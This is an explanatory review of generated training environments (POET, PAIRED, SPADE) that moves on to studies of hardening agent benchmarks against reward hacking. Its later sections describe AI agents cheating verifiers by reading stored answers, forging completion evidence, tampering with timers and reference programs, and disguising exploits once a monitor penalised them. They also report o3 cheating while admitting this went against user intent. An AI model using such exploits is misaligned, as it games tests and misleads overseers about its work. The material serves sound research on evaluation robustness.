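| Course | Best score in five direct runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

POET's walkers had scored above 230 on all five. The walkers that trained directly learned to stop in front of a difficult obstacle, because a walker loses 100 points for falling and none for standing still.

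Wang and colleagues also tried a simple curriculum, which made a flat course gradually more like the target and used as much computing as POET had. It often solved the easiest of three groups of courses but fell short on the two harder ones. Without transfers, POET itself solved no courses in the hardest group.

These comparisons favour POET, because the targets were courses it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Still, the results are good evidence that walkers can learn skills by moving between a series of manageable courses that they don't learn by practising directly on the target. The part of the program that made the courses used random changes and a few score limits, and had no skill at walking.

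### Why the hardest level is a poor teacher

Somebody has to choose POET's score limits, and limits that suit one kind of walker may not suit another. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a reward that would lead a generator to the right difficulty without hand-chosen limits. In their main example, the generator places blocks in a grid and the agent has to find its way to a goal.

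Placing blocks at random rarely produces even a wall, let alone a maze. But if the generator is rewarded whenever the agent fails, it can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing.

Dennis and colleagues instead rewarded the generator for regret, which is the best score achievable in an environment minus the agent's score. Suppose reaching the goal is worth one point and the generator can choose between two mazes.

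| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a generator is rewarded for lowering the agent's score, it picks a walled-off maze that can't be solved, and it never gains by changing it. Rewarding the generator for regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's, leads it to pick a solvable maze instead. Once the agent averages 0.9 out of a possible 1 on that maze, regret is only 0.1, so the generator earns more by finding another maze that the agent could solve but usually doesn't.

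The trouble is that nobody knows the best achievable score in a newly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent. The generator builds a maze, and two agents play it separately. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is on the generator's side. The program calculates

estimated regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

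The protagonist and the antagonist each play every maze several times, and the program estimates the gap between them by subtracting the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best one. Playing several times makes the estimate less noisy. Reinforcement learning trains the generator and the antagonist to widen this gap and the protagonist to narrow it. If walls make a maze impossible to solve, both agents score zero, so the generator gets no reward.

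Dennis and colleagues report that the mazes became more complex as the agents learned. PAIRED's agents also did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed environments than agents trained on random levels or against a generator that maximised difficulty.

### What PAIRED guarantees

The mathematical guarantee is that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, no other agent could have a lower worst-case regret than the protagonist. Worst-case regret is an agent's regret in whichever environment is worst for it.

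Dennis and colleagues also prove that an agent with the lowest possible worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible, if two conditions hold. The first is that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap in scores between the two groups is larger than the spread within either. The second is that a single agent could succeed in every environment where success is possible.

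For example, suppose successes score from 0.8 to 1 and failures from 0 to 0.1. An agent that succeeds inefficiently has a regret of at most 0.2, while an agent that fails in a solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.7. To minimize its worst regret, an agent therefore has to solve every solvable maze.

Training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The generator and both agents keep changing in response to one another, and could cycle through the same strategies as co-evolving populations do. The guarantee also covers only the environments the generator can build.

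### Regret that no agent can reduce

Even at an equilibrium, the generator can get stuck. Suppose a goal is behind one of two identical doors, opening the wrong door ends the game, and the generator picks the side at random. An agent that knew the right door would score 1, but one that has to guess averages 0.5 no matter how long it trains, so its regret stays at 0.5.

Now suppose the same agent averages 0.6 in an ordinary maze that it could learn to solve every time. Its regret there is only 0.4, so the generator keeps choosing the doors. The agent has nothing left to learn from them and never practises the maze. The guarantee still holds because the agent's worst-case regret is as low as possible, but training no longer improves the agent. Michael Beukman and colleagues raised this problem of irreducible regret in 2024.

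PAIRED's way of reducing noise can also count luck as regret. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist are identical, and each guesses a door again on every attempt. The antagonist's best score in four attempts averages 0.94, while the protagonist's average score is 0.5. The generator would receive a reward of 0.44 even though neither agent is better.

### When the antagonist pulls ahead

In practice PAIRED often does worse than its theory suggests. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing game in which the generator drew a track by placing 12 points. Early in training, the generator found tracks that the protagonist drove badly, and the protagonist never recovered. The tracks then became simpler, because the antagonist still did well on simple tracks and the protagonist did not. After 5 million training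 steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy, even though the two agents had used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks.

The generator was rewarded for the performance gap between the agents, and a gap on an easy track counted as much as an equal gap on a hard one. Nothing in the reward favored tracks that would help the protagonist catch up.

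The generator also has a difficult learning problem. In the maze it must set more than 169 values before it gets any feedback on the result, and it tended to settle on a narrow range of designs. Mediratta and colleagues tried rewarding more varied choices, replacing the generator's network with a program that randomly edits promising levels, and having the protagonist copy the antagonist. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat the leading methods in mazes and racing. The failures are therefore not evidence that regret is a bad target, though a sound target alone was not enough to make training work.

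### A generator that seemed to take sides

Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot. According to Dharna and colleagues, the generator could change the resistance of a joint while the robot was moving. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap in their scores without finding a real weakness in the protagonist, and training failed.

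The researchers never established how the generator told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the generator could identify them from the robot's position. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognise, since both gained from a wider gap.

PAIRED's formula measures regret only if both agents face the same environment. They do in the maze task, because the generator finishes building the maze before either agent starts. In the robot task, the generator kept adjusting the forces in the environment during play, so it could give the agents different tests. Fixing the whole sequence of forces in advance and using it for both agents should prevent this.

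### Estimating regret from surprise

Many later methods don't use an antagonist. During training, an agent's network usually learns to predict how many points it will earn. These methods use the errors in its predictions as a stand-in for regret, because a surprising result suggests the agent has more to learn.

An agent can have high regret without being surprised, though. If it always fails in a solvable maze and has learned to expect failure, it isn't surprised, but its regret is as high as it can be. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues reported that common estimates of regret in fact track how often the agent succeeds. A generator that relies on such an estimate may therefore choose levels by a different criterion from the one in the theory, and the theory's guarantees don't apply to it.

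### Language models that write the levels

POET and PAIRED can only set the values their designers left open, but a language model can write a new environment as a program. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to write both the levels and the programs that play them, called policies.

For each new level, the model writes several policies, and COvolve keeps the best. COvolve then tests all the policies it has kept against every level so far and works out how often to use each policy. Finally, the model writes several variations of the latest level, and COvolve keeps the one on which this mix of policies does worst.

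A mix of policies can be more reliable than any single policy. Suppose policy A succeeds every time on an old level but only 20% of the time on a new one, while B succeeds 40% of the time on the old level and 80% on the new one. Using A for a third of attempts and B for the rest gives a 60% success rate on both levels. Alone, A's worst rate is 20% and B's is 40%.

Sygkounas and colleagues tested the results on standard mazes and in a driving simulator, using a town that had not appeared in training. The scores are out of 1.

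| Test | Latest policy | Equal mix of all policies | COvolve's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-room maze | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Large maze with a locked door | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

On the standard mazes, which were much simpler than the ones COvolve had produced, the latest policy did just as well as COvolve's mix. Only the driving result favours the mix here, and that result comes from two runs. The mix mattered more on COvolve's own levels, where the latest policy did worse on some of the earlier levels.

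As with POET, the gradual increase in difficulty mattered. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked the model to write a policy directly for the hardest level, it consistently failed, even after repeated revisions.

COvolve rewards difficulty, which can favor impossible levels, the problem PAIRED was meant to solve. To prevent this, the researchers made the model build levels with helper functions that keep them solvable. They suggest regret as a more principled alternative for future work.

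### A model that designs games for itself

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does use regret. A single language model is both designer and player. It writes a small game in Python, including the rules and scoring, along with a hint, then plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret is the difference between the two average scores.

The player with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. The regret is close to zero if the game is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the player has already mastered the game, because it doesn't need the hint. In one game about audio settings, a hint that narrowed the search raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.65, so the designer received some reward for that game.

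But even this system relies more on success rate than on regret. Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward, and the other 60% depends on how often the player wins without the hint. The designer gets all of that second part if the player wins between 40% and 60% of the time, and less outside that range. Calling a coin toss, like guessing a random number, produces no regret, but it would still earn the designer the whole 60%.

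Liu and colleagues tested models on eight benchmarks in maths, science, programming and reasoning, none of which they had used for training. The table gives average scores for a model with 30 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| Fixed set of games that the same model wrote beforehand | 51.4 |
| 400 environments engineered by people | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
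| SPADE without a memory of past games | 53.2 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE with neither memory nor training for the designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

In the GPT-5.5 comparison, adapting to the agent seems to have mattered more than the designer's own ability. GPT-5.5 is the stronger model, but it wrote all its games in advance, and they were worth 2.8 points. The weaker designer could respond to the player, and its games were worth 8.1 points. However, the GPT-5.5 version also lacked the memory of past games, which may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also chose the best stage of training for each version by its score on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of all the versions.

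SPADE's designer needed outside ideas, so it received new extracts from web pages and textbooks each time it wrote games. Without these extracts, it once wrote the same game about a rotating maze 41 times in a row.

Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium the player could not improve on any valid game. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the player to the best achievable score, but real hints fell well short of that. With the two smaller models they tested, the estimated regret was below zero for long stretches, meaning that the player did worse with the hint than without it. Training still improved these models by 5.2 and 5.7 points, even though the proof's assumption did not hold.

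The benchmark gains are also unusually good evidence that skills learned in generated environments can be useful elsewhere. POET tested its walkers only in the simulator they trained in, and COvolve moved its drivers only to another town within their training simulator.

### Environments that change their own rules

Most of these systems keep the rules of the game fixed, but in *Autoverse* (Earle and Togelius, 2024) the rules evolve too. The games take place on a grid of tiles, and each rule replaces one pattern of tiles with another. Random mutations change the rules, the points attached to them and the starting map. For example, a mutation might create a rule that turns a wall into food whenever the player pushes against it, which would make eating walls the best strategy.

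Earle and Togelius judged how demanding a game was by running a search program on it and counting the situations the program examined before it found its best solution. Evolution favoured games with high counts. Most of them were chaotic, with more than half their tiles changing at every step.

This looks like another exploit, this time by the environment instead of the agent. A search takes longer if it never reaches the same situation twice, so constant change raises the count even if the player's moves have no effect. Earle and Togelius think this can't be the whole explanation, because chaotic games remained common late in evolution. They suspect that those games also responded strongly to the player's moves. Either way, the games were hard for people to interpret, and Earle and Togelius suggest having people or language models steer evolution towards more interesting ones.

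They built the game language, evolved the games and trained a network to imitate the search program's solutions. On games it had not trained on, the network scored about 166 when it could see the rules and 152 when it couldn't, but scores varied enough to make this a weak result. They also proposed a further stage, in which an agent would learn by reinforcement while the rules kept evolving to surprise it. They say in the abstract that this improved the agents, but they report no figures for that stage, and in the conclusion they leave how to train an agent this way to future work.

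A bolder proposal is to let a system change how it evolves. Zong and colleagues sort existing research into three stages. In the first, agents adapt to one another in a fixed environment, as in hide-and-seek. In the second, the environment adapts too, as in POET and COvolve. In the third, which they call meta co-evolution, the system also determines what evolves, when, where and by what method, and how to judge the result. POET would reach that stage if it could change its own score limits, how it mutates courses and what counts as solving one.

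This last stage is still mostly an idea. Zong and colleagues say that only limited work meets their definition, and most of their examples are forerunners in which a single agent revises its own methods. They hope that changing the method will overcome the plateaus that existing systems reach. Their definition of open-ended progress requires that ability grow without limit, which no experiment could confirm.

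Such a system would also make exploits harder to recognise. Sims could see that his falling towers were not walking, because his idea of walking stayed the same. If a system can revise how it judges success, it can raise its score by choosing an easier standard. Zong and colleagues warn that such a system might change which behaviour it rewards and preserves. They recommend monitoring, points at which people can intervene, and a way to return to an earlier state that people have checked, but they don't work out how to do any of this.

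### Faults that harder levels leave in place

Most of these methods make levels harder without changing the underlying simulator. POET can widen a gap, but it can't correct the program that calculates what happens when a foot hits the ground. If that program leaked energy, as Sims's did, walkers could exploit the leak on every course. Transfers would help spread the trick, because a walker that used it would often outscore the one already assigned to a course.

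Regret doesn't reveal such faults either. Suppose a fault in a maze program lets agents pass through a wall and score 1, while the intended route takes longer and scores 0.6.

| Who uses the fault | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the antagonist | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the protagonist | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

If only the antagonist has found the fault, the generator gains by building more mazes where the fault can be exploited, and the protagonist can close the gap by learning the exploit. Once both agents use it, the regret is zero and the generator turns to other mazes. If only the protagonist uses it, the generator avoids those mazes. The fault remains in every case, and the spread of the exploit would look like learning to anyone watching the regret fall from 0.4 to zero.

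How serious this is depends on what the generator can change. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation varied gravity and the weight of the cube, so its robot hand could not depend on one exact value of either. A regret-seeking generator that controlled friction might also stop a protagonist's trick from working, as long as the antagonist could still succeed. But someone has to give the generator that control, and a fault that can be exploited at every setting would remain.

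SPADE's games have no shared physics to exploit, but each new program can contain new mistakes. The system discards games that don't run, and for tasks that involve software tools it also checks that the player can meet every goal. These checks don't ensure that winning takes the intended skill. If a hint pointed the player towards a mistake in the scoring code, the game would show high regret and the designer would get more reward for writing similar games. The gains on outside benchmarks suggest that such games did not dominate SPADE's training.

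*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, finds that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established. There is much less research on measuring its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the situation it represents. A generator can therefore make an environment harder without anyone having a good way to tell whether it has also become less realistic.

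## Benchmarks repaired by models weaker than the agents they test

If an environment has to be as capable as the agents inside it, a weak model should be unable to protect a test from a stronger one. Overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University, Stanford University and the company Fewshot tested this in 2026 on benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI agents. Weak models repaired the benchmarks' verifiers so that known and likely exploits would fail, a process researchers call hardening. Stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers.

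### How many tasks an agent can pass by cheating

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) began by counting the exploitable tasks in five collections where an agent works by typing commands, for example to repair a program or set up a server. They told three leading models to pass each task without doing the work, and did not show them the verifiers' code. The models passed 4,848 times, and another model judged three quarters of those passes to be cheating. At least one cheat worked on 323 of the 1,968 tasks, or 16%.

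Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later raised that figure to 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used collection, the count rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the increase probably comes from a different way of counting tasks that appear in more than one collection.

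The same types of exploit recurred, such as reading answers from unguarded files, replacing system programs and forging evidence that the work was done. One task required display software, and an agent could fake its presence in three unrelated ways, so a repair that stopped one would have left the other two open.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits ten popular benchmarks with BenchJack, a system that directs a programming agent to look for eight common kinds of design flaw and build a working exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The team then alternated attacks and patches on four benchmarks, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from almost 100% to under 10%. It had chosen four without what it calls fatal design flaws, so the others may be harder to repair.

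These audits show what agents can do when asked to cheat. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for deliberate cheating in 3,810 passing runs from ordinary evaluations. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, they found that Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% of the tasks they compared, the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%, and Fable 5.1 on 11%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the cheating consisted of finding the official solution in the project's stored history.

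Capability alone doesn't determine how much an agent cheats. The results before the last generation suggest that more capable agents exploit more, but Fable 5.1 seems to have failed honestly on tasks where Fable 5 cheated. It passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had cheated on 12 of those 13. Fable 5.1 was surely no worse at finding a stored solution, so the difference may come from how its developers trained it. It may also come from the conditions under which the models ran, such as access to the network, which Luo and colleagues warn they did not standardise.

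### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

In the loop that Zhong and colleagues designed, three language-model agents take turns:

1. The hacker tries to pass the task without doing it. It gets up to three attempts and sees summaries of its earlier failures.
2. If an exploit works, the fixer edits the verifier to block it.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the program discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

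The loop stops after the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. In the full version, the hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers working on different tasks can share repairs.

The first trial used KernelBench, in which agents write programs for graphics processors and are scored on how much faster those programs run than a reference program. Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, then attacked the repaired verifier without seeing its code. Their success rates fell to zero, from 76% and 61% on the original verifier.

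The final verifier also rejected every honest solution. To save computing, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single stored solution. That solution didn't use the standard method for submitting such programs, so the fixer couldn't tell that it had blocked that method along with the exploits. The researchers then showed the fixer one of the rejected honest programs and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's passed, and the attacks still failed. They measured these results on one of the 100 tasks, though the tasks share the same verifier.

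The second trial covered 77 Terminal Bench tasks, this time with a real solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 39% of the time before the repairs and 17% afterwards, but its success rate when solving tasks honestly also fell, from 76% to 65%. In a task about debugging a statistical program, a new check stopped agents from faking a result but also rejected some honest attempts that took a different approach. Another task could not be repaired because it required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks exactly like ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

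### Isolation and three checks on every repair

Zeng and colleagues changed the procedure in October. Before any attack, their program moves the verifier into a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the agent can't alter. The program decides which files the verifier needs by running a known solution and recording what changes, then copies only those files across. An agent gains nothing by tampering with the programs on its own machine, because the verifier uses clean copies.

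The hacker then looks for what isolation has missed. It can read the verifier's code and the list of files that cross into the sandbox, and the fixer can change either. Each repair has to pass three checks:

- **Review.** A model reads the repair and rejects it if it removes a real check, hides the tests or changes what counts as finishing the task.
- **Replay.** Every stored honest solution must still pass.
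- **Fresh solve.** A solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the official solution must complete the task.

The last check is useful because stored solutions can't cover every honest approach. One repair passed all 11 replays, but its shortened list left out a file that the fresh solver's program needed. The system rejected the repair, and the fixer added the file to the list and kept the new protection.

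The weak model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran the loop for up to 15 rounds on each Terminal Bench task. The recorded fees came to about $1.45 a task.

### What a stronger attacker could still do

Three stronger models attacked 102 of the Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded when it received only the task, when it also received descriptions of eight published exploits, and when it could read the verifier's code.

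| Stage | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Isolation only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

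Against attacks without hints, isolation accounts for 40 of the 58 points of improvement. It required little skill and no search for exploits. A similarly simple fix, a copy of the game, would have stopped all five attacks in Gallego's experiment. But isolation did little to stop an attacker that could read the code. Nearly all the improvement there came from the repairs, and almost two thirds of the attacks still worked at the end.

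The other attackers' results were similar. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 43.5% to 7.8% without hints and from 82.4% to 49.3% with the code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 23.2% to 8.2% and from 83.3% to 40.2%.

The gains shrank quickly. When Opus 5 could read the code, the first two rounds of repairs lowered its success rate by 19 points, and the next 13 rounds lowered it by only 14. The last five rounds lowered it by an average of 0.8 points each. Even if that rate held, stopping every attack would take about 80 more rounds.

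Without hints, Opus 5 still succeeded in 12.1% of its attacks after 15 rounds. All of the successes were on 17.6% of the tasks, so attacks on those tasks worked about two times in three. An agent trained on those tasks could still earn a lot of reward by cheating.

Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These figures are again for Opus 5.

| Version | Honest attempts | Attacks with the verifier's code |
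|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.2 | 63.1 |
| Weak hacker can't read the verifier's code | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| Fixer can't change which files cross over | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| No isolation | 91.2 | 92.8 |
| One repair after a batch of attacks, with checks | 93.8 | 83.3 |
| One repair after a batch of attacks, without checks | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| Full loop without the three checks | 71.2 | 57.5 |

Without access to the verifier's code, the weak hacker added little to what isolation had already achieved. It seems to have stopped finding new hacks early, since Opus 5's success rate without hints was 26.8% after two rounds of this version and 25.8% after fifteen.

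For the single repair, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated verifier, and the fixer then dealt with them all at once. This worked less well than repeated repair, probably because the hacker found some exploits only after the fixer had blocked easier ones. But a single repair cost only $0.24 a task, so some of the difference may come from spending less.

Dropping all three checks produced the most secure verifier in the table, but it rejected many honest solutions. Dropping only one left honest success between 87.6% and 93.5%, which suggests the checks catch many of the same mistakes.

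### Zero per cent without the code and 81% with it

On KernelBench, where the slightly stronger GPT-5.6 Terra did the repairs, the results depended even more on whether the attacker could see the verifier's code. After hardening, Sol and Opus 5 never succeeded without the code on 53 tasks, and Gemini succeeded in 1.9% of its attempts. Most of the protection came from isolation, which had already lowered the three rates to between 0% and 3.1%. With the code, the attackers still succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts, and Opus 5, which never succeeded without it, did so four times out of five.

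In one KernelBench task, the hacker first tampered with the stored answers, then read them, then altered the reference program. After repairs blocked these exploits, it submitted a program that computed correct results while the verifier was checking them but returned empty results, which took little computation, while the verifier was timing it. The fixer then made the verifier check the results of the timed runs. Ofria's digital organisms had exploited the same kind of gap between a test and ordinary running, and the remedy was similar.

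The hacker then computed one correct answer and reused it, so the fixer supplied new input for every run. After that, three attacks failed and the loop labelled the task robust. Opus 5 later defeated it by doing the work on a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

Some designers now build in such defences from the start. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, uses verifiers that check correctness and speed on different inputs, generated only at grading time. Its designers attacked these verifiers during development.

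The method worked less well on SETA, a large and varied collection of automatically generated tasks. On 155 of these, Opus 5's success without hints fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and its success with the code fell from 98.9% to 74.2%. Honest success fell by 5 points for Opus 5 and by 8 for Gemini.

### What an information advantage can replace

A weak model that can read a verifier's code doesn't have to guess how the verifier works. In the June study, the hacker noticed from the code that a KernelBench score is a ratio of two running times. It slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the verifier reported a speed-up of more than 90,000 times. An attacker could think of this trick without seeing the code, but no attacker found it in 49 attempts made without the code.

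This counts against the strict claim that a tester must be at least as capable as the agent it tests. Luna was weaker than all three attackers, but on Terminal Bench its repairs cut their success rate without hints to less than half of what remained after isolation. Luna's advantage came from having information the attackers lacked, and it shrank when they got the same information. The more capable attackers then found a great deal that Luna had missed.

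How long the advantage lasts therefore depends on how long the verifier stays secret. Zeng and colleagues plan to release their hardened verifiers, which will help other researchers but could also put the code into later models' training data. An agent in training can also use its rewards to infer some of what a hidden verifier accepts. Similarly, the attacker that beat KataGo could learn by playing a frozen opponent as often as it needed.

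The weak model must also be able to solve the task itself, because otherwise the fresh solve would fail and the system would reject every repair. Zeng and colleagues tested only tasks that Luna could solve, so their results don't show whether a weak model could harden a test that only a stronger one can pass. Stored solutions might partly replace the fresh solve, since Opus 5's honest success was still 91.5% when the researchers left it out. But people would have to supply those solutions for tasks the weak model can't solve.

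### Who decides what counts as cheating

An attack counted as a success in the October study only if the verifier accepted it and GPT-5.6 Sol judged it to be cheating. Sol was also one of the attackers. If it tends not to classify the kinds of shortcut it takes itself as cheating, its own success rates will be too low. The falls in attack success are more reliable, because the same judge scored the attacks before and after the repairs, but the repairs could also drive attackers towards subtler exploits that the judge misses. The honest rates count every pass, and nobody checked whether some of those passes were cheating.

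People have checked a few of the judges' decisions. Zhong and colleagues went through the first 49 environments in which their judge had found cheating and agreed that each contained some. This is reassuring about false accusations, but it can't reveal cheating that the judge overlooked.

In Luo and colleagues' paper, two authors independently classified 39 passing runs as legitimate, deliberate cheating, or undeserved for some other reason. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 cases, and the same author was stricter in the other five. On the 31 runs where they agreed fully, the paper's system of model judges gave the same answers. So the judges did well on clear cases, but people don't always agree about what counts as cheating.

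### Repairs made while the agent learns

Zeng and colleagues left it to future work to run their loop while an agent trains. A month later, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) reported such an experiment at the Chinese company Tencent in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*. They trained a small language model (4 billion parameters) on 256 programming tasks whose verifiers had eight kinds of flaw. The model had already been shown 3,000 examples of cheating, so it had methods to try.

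With no repairs, 36.9% of all attempts passed by cheating, and the rate reached 66% in the last ten steps of training. When a larger model repaired the environments during training, the overall rate was 0.06%. The agent trained with repairs also learned more. It honestly solved 46.7% of 120 new tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% for the agent trained without them.

An attempt that cheated kept its reward, and the repair affected only later attempts. Punishing an agent for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. In a comparison run, the researchers withheld the reward whenever a monitoring model found cheating in the agent's reasoning or code. The agent began to describe its exploits as ordinary engineering, and before training was half finished, the monitor was catching fewer than 1% of them.

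Penalties based on what the code did when it ran kept cheating down to 0.14% without leading the agent to hide it. But they also penalized slow programs that didn't cheat, and the agent given these penalties solved only 38.3% of the new tasks.

A repair had to make the suspicious program fail while a known honest program still passed. In a false alarm, the suspicious program is also honest, so no fair repair can do both and the system leaves the environment unchanged. It did so for all 448 false alarms in the two runs that Lu and colleagues checked.

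They also compared repairing tasks during training with repairing them all beforehand. Hardening each task separately fixed only 9 of the 256, and cheating was as common as with no repairs. Copying the early repairs to similar tasks fixed 192, and cheating fell to 0.05%, so a fixed environment may be able to keep up with a learning agent. The resulting agent solved 41.7% of the new tasks, five percentage points less than with repairs during training, though that gap is uncertain with only 120 tasks. Much of the benefit therefore came from copying repairs, which was easy because the researchers had built 32 tasks with each kind of flaw. Real collections are likely to be less uniform.

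In another run, repairs began only after the agent was already cheating habitually. The repairs removed the reward for cheating on the training tasks, and cheating there fell from 88% to zero within two steps. But the agent still cheated in 86% of its attempts on new tasks with unrepaired verifiers, so it remained ready to cheat where it was still rewarded.

The repairing model had eight times as many parameters as the agent. The experiment shows that repair during training can work, but it doesn't test whether a weaker model could keep up with a stronger agent.

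### When the evaluator and the agent share a mistake

The Qwen Team (2026) argue in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves, so the verifier has to evolve with it. In one experiment, a monitor penalised a list of suspicious actions, such as looking up the official fix. A reviewing model regularly examined recent attempts and added new tricks to the list. Across three programming benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

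These figures are hard to interpret because the monitor that shaped the training also measured the result. If the agent had learned a trick not on the list, its passes would have counted as clean. The reviewing model reduces this risk, but only for tricks it can recognise.

Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that evaluators and agents that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. An evaluator improves by learning from errors that somebody notices, so the process doesn't correct an error that neither side detects, and the scores can still look excellent. The populations of chess players that all lost on purpose when playing black were stuck in a similar way.

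The danger is probably greatest when the same model serves as both hacker and agent, because two similar models may overlook the same things. Two copies of KataGo, for example, both overlooked attacks on large rings of stones. Zhong and colleagues see an advantage in this arrangement, because a hacker that resembles the agent should think of the same exploits. That helps with the exploits the agent would find today.

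One of Lu and colleagues' methods has the same limit. Some of their tasks had only two or three tests, which an agent could pass with a formula that was wrong for other inputs. To detect this, the system ran several passing programs on five new inputs. If their answers differed, at least one program had to be wrong, and the system could investigate without knowing the right answer. Cheating on these tasks fell from 22.3% to 2.1%. But this check misses mistakes that all the programs make. The system also compared unanimous answers with the task description, which helps only if that comparison doesn't repeat the mistake.

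Attacks devised by people reveal some of the flaws that the models miss. In the June study, hardening cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks on Terminal Bench by more than half, but the success rate of eight exploits found by people fell only from 50% to 39%. When the weak hacker couldn't read the verifier's code, the repairs made those eight exploits succeed more often, apparently because the fixers had added new mechanisms that the exploits could use.

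The October study tested the same eight exploits, and its loop was not given them either. Opus 5 succeeded with them in 5% of attempts on the hardened verifiers, compared with 82% without isolation. Isolation protected the verifiers from exploits that the weak model had not found, because it closed the route they all used.

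## Training and test environments at AI companies

Hardening a benchmark takes several rounds of attack and repair for every task. AI companies add new training environments all the time, and at least one company was building them faster than it could check them.

### Models that know they are cheating

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run.

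In one case, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring software timed the program and compared its output with a correct answer. But o3's program found the answer the software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing.

METR suggests that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. Attackers who could read a verifier's code also did far better in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran o3 with different supporting software, so METR can't tell how much each difference mattered.

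Sims's towers could not have known that he wanted them to walk, but when METR asked o3 whether one of its plans to cheat respected the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it consistently described its shortcut as acceptable. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. The model still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR also pays people to try its tasks and rewards high scores, and it knows of only one person who cheated in the way the models do.

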